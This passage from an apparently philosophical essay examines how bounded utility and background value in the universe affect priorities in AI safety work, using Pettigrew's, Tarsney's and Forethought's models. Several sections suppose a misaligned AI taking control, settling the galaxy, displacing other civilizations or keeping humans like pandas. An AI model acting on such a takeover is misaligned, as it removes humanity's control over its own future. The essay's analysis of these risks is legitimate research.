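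The argument assumes that preventing extinction makes good and miserable futures more likely in the same proportion. That assumption is doubtful for AI, because some safety work also makes it harder to build AI that serves a tyrant or treats digital minds cruelly. In Pettigrew's model, the donation adds 10⁻¹² to the chance of a miserable future. If it also prevented one in 100,000 of the miserable futures that would otherwise occur, it would cancel that increase, and the cautious donor would have no reason to refuse. By the same reasoning, she should be wary of work that keeps humanity alive no matter who controls the technology.

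Forethought derives a similar worry from bounded utility. It argues that only an upper bound is intuitive, since a hell ten times as large seems about ten times as bad. Suppose that a happy civilization in the solar system is close to the best possible world and that badness has no limit. Then humanity's survival has negative expected value if there is more than a one in 10²² chance that someone will fill all of the roughly 10²² star systems within reach with suffering.

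This result depends on what else the universe contains. Under the running function, gains and losses of the same size again count almost equally if the background value is positive and much larger than anything humanity could add or destroy. Someone who wants a utility function with a low upper bound and no lower bound therefore has a stronger reason than other bounded agents to hope that many aliens live happy lives.

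### If alignment is equally hard for everyone

Other civilizations may also have to make powerful AI pursue its makers' goals. The harder this is, the more of them will have failed, and the less value the universe may hold. So the difficulty of alignment affects both how much safety research on Earth helps and how much background value there is. Tarsney's theorems require these two quantities to be independent, so they don't cover this case.

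Suppose, for example, that alignment is equally likely to be hard or easy. If it is hard, b has a Laplace distribution with ρ = 10¹², which represents little more than uncertainty about Earth's past. If it is easy, ρ is 10²⁰, because other civilizations flourish or make each other miserable on a huge scale. Both distributions are centered on zero, and only the 10¹⁷ future counts. If research is equally likely to succeed in either case, it dominates saving one life when its chance of success exceeds about 10⁻¹². The researcher in the table has a chance of 10⁻¹¹ per sure life, about ten times that threshold.

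But perhaps her work can succeed only if alignment is easy. To dominate the alternative, its overall chance of success then has to exceed 5 × 10⁻¹⁰. Her career no longer meets that threshold, though the government's program still does. If her work can succeed only when alignment is hard, it never dominates, whatever its chance of success. At extremely low levels of total value, nearly all the probability comes from the wide background, where only the safe bet does any good. Few people care only about worlds that bad, so this failure to dominate matters less in practice. Even a tiny chance of helping when alignment is easy would remove it.

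An agent with a low bound on total value has a simpler reason to care about the case where alignment is hard. Suppose b is known to be zero if alignment is hard and 10²⁰ if it is easy. With k at 10¹⁰, securing the long future adds 10¹³ times as much utility in the hard case as in the easy one. The agent should prefer research that would still work if alignment is hard to research that only helps if it is easy, even if the former were a trillion times less likely to succeed. A risk-neutral agent would pick whichever was more likely to succeed.

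Such an extreme ratio comes from assuming an exactly empty universe and a low bound, so it isn't practical advice. But the direction is the same for every k, so any agent with this function has some extra reason to work on scenarios where other civilizations also fail.

### An AI that spreads

A large asteroid would end human history but leave the rest of the galaxy unchanged, whereas a misaligned AI might go on to settle the galaxy. This difference affects how bad the catastrophe is and which parts of the universe count as background.

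Suppose that neighboring civilizations would eventually settle 30% of the galaxies that humanity could have reached, and would use them equally well. If an asteroid caused human extinction, the loss would be 7 × 10¹⁶ lives instead of 10¹⁷. After an AI takeover, the AI might hold those galaxies itself, in which case the full 10¹⁷ would be lost.

It could be worse than that if the AI also displaces civilizations that already exist. Suppose the only other value in the universe is a neighboring civilization within the AI's reach, worth 10¹⁷ lives. To a risk-neutral agent, losing both civilizations is twice as bad as losing one. To the bounded agent with k at 10¹⁰, it is about 20 million times as bad, because the neighbor alone would have kept her utility close to its ceiling. Background value doesn't lower the stakes of a disaster that would destroy it. But most of the universe is probably beyond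 the reach of anything launched from Earth, and she can still count on whatever value exists there.

An AI civilization might also have value of its own. Forethought describes an AI that takes control, creates a future of almost no value and keeps humans around much as we keep pandas. That would be an existential catastrophe without extinction. But if the AI created minds with good lives, and achieved even 1% of what humanity would have achieved, 10¹⁵ lives would remain. A risk-neutral agent would consider this nearly as bad as an empty universe, while the bounded agent, with no other background value, would consider it only a hundred-thousandth as bad. How much a cautious person should give to AI safety therefore depends on whether misaligned AIs would have lives worth living. This hardly affects a risk-neutral person unless those lives would be very good.

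### Survival or a better future

If background value makes a bounded utility function nearly linear, the long future again has enormous weight. It doesn't follow that preventing extinction should come first. Forethought separates two ways in which an action can improve the future. Let P be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe and K the expected value of the future if we do. The subscript b stands for doing nothing and x for the action. The action's total effect is

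(Pₓ − P_b) × K_b + Pₓ × (Kₓ − K_b)

The first term is the value of making survival more likely, and the second is the value of making a surviving civilization better.

In Forethought's example, cheap bioweapons create a 1% risk of extinction. A strong world government would remove the risk but make the world 5% worse at all later times, by reducing diversity and locking in authoritarian control. The gain from survival is 0.01K and the loss of quality is 0.05K, so on a linear view creating the government would be a mistake.

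The bounded agent in an empty universe would welcome the government. If the future is worth 10¹⁷ lives and k is 10¹⁰, making it 5% worse lowers her utility by about five billionths of a unit, while removing the risk raises it by a hundredth. She would accept the government even if it destroyed 99.999% of the future's value, since 10¹² lives would remain. If there is also a known background worth 10²⁰ lives, she refuses the government whenever it makes the future more than about 1% worse. The argument from a vast universe therefore makes the long future important again, but it also removes her reason for putting survival above everything else.

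On linear views, a surviving civilization could easily fall far short of what is possible, as the solar-system eutopia does. Suppose the likely outcome of survival is worth only 1% of the best future. Then raising the chance of survival from 99% to 100% increases the expected value of the future by about 1%, while raising the value of that outcome from 1% to 2% of the best future doubles it.

This comparison doesn't cover which is easier to do. Forethought suggests that people could spread power more widely among the institutions that govern advanced AI, settle the legal status of digital minds carefully, or delay dividing up space until there has been more time for moral reflection. Forethought argues that later generations may not be able to undo whatever we achieve, because advanced AI could make some arrangements effectively permanent this century. Securing survival may not be enough,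 because a ruler could learn what is good and not care, or avoid learning it to keep the goals she already has. We therefore can't assume that any decent civilization will eventually work out what is good and pursue it.

If these replies are right, AI safety in the narrow sense competes with work on who controls AI and what they use it for. Some projects help with both. Slowing AI development, for example, could leave more time for alignment research and for deciding how to share power.

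Tarsney's argument treats work that makes survival more likely differently from work that improves the future if civilization survives. Suppose one project might save a mediocre future worth 10¹⁵ lives, and another might raise such a future's value to 10¹⁷. A risk-neutral donor prefers the second if its chance of success is more than one ninety-ninth of the first's. But if the donor's uncertainty about background value follows a Laplace distribution with Tarsney's interquartile range of 10¹⁴ lives, the second project dominates the first only if it is about a million times as likely to succeed. Both futures are large compared with that uncertainty, so a cautious donor may treat them as almost equally good. Her uncertainty would have to be much wider than 10¹⁷ lives before dominance required anything close to the risk-neutral choice. With Tarsney's figure, dominance may require her to make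 survival more likely instead of saving a life, but it leaves her free to ignore how good the surviving civilization turns out to be.
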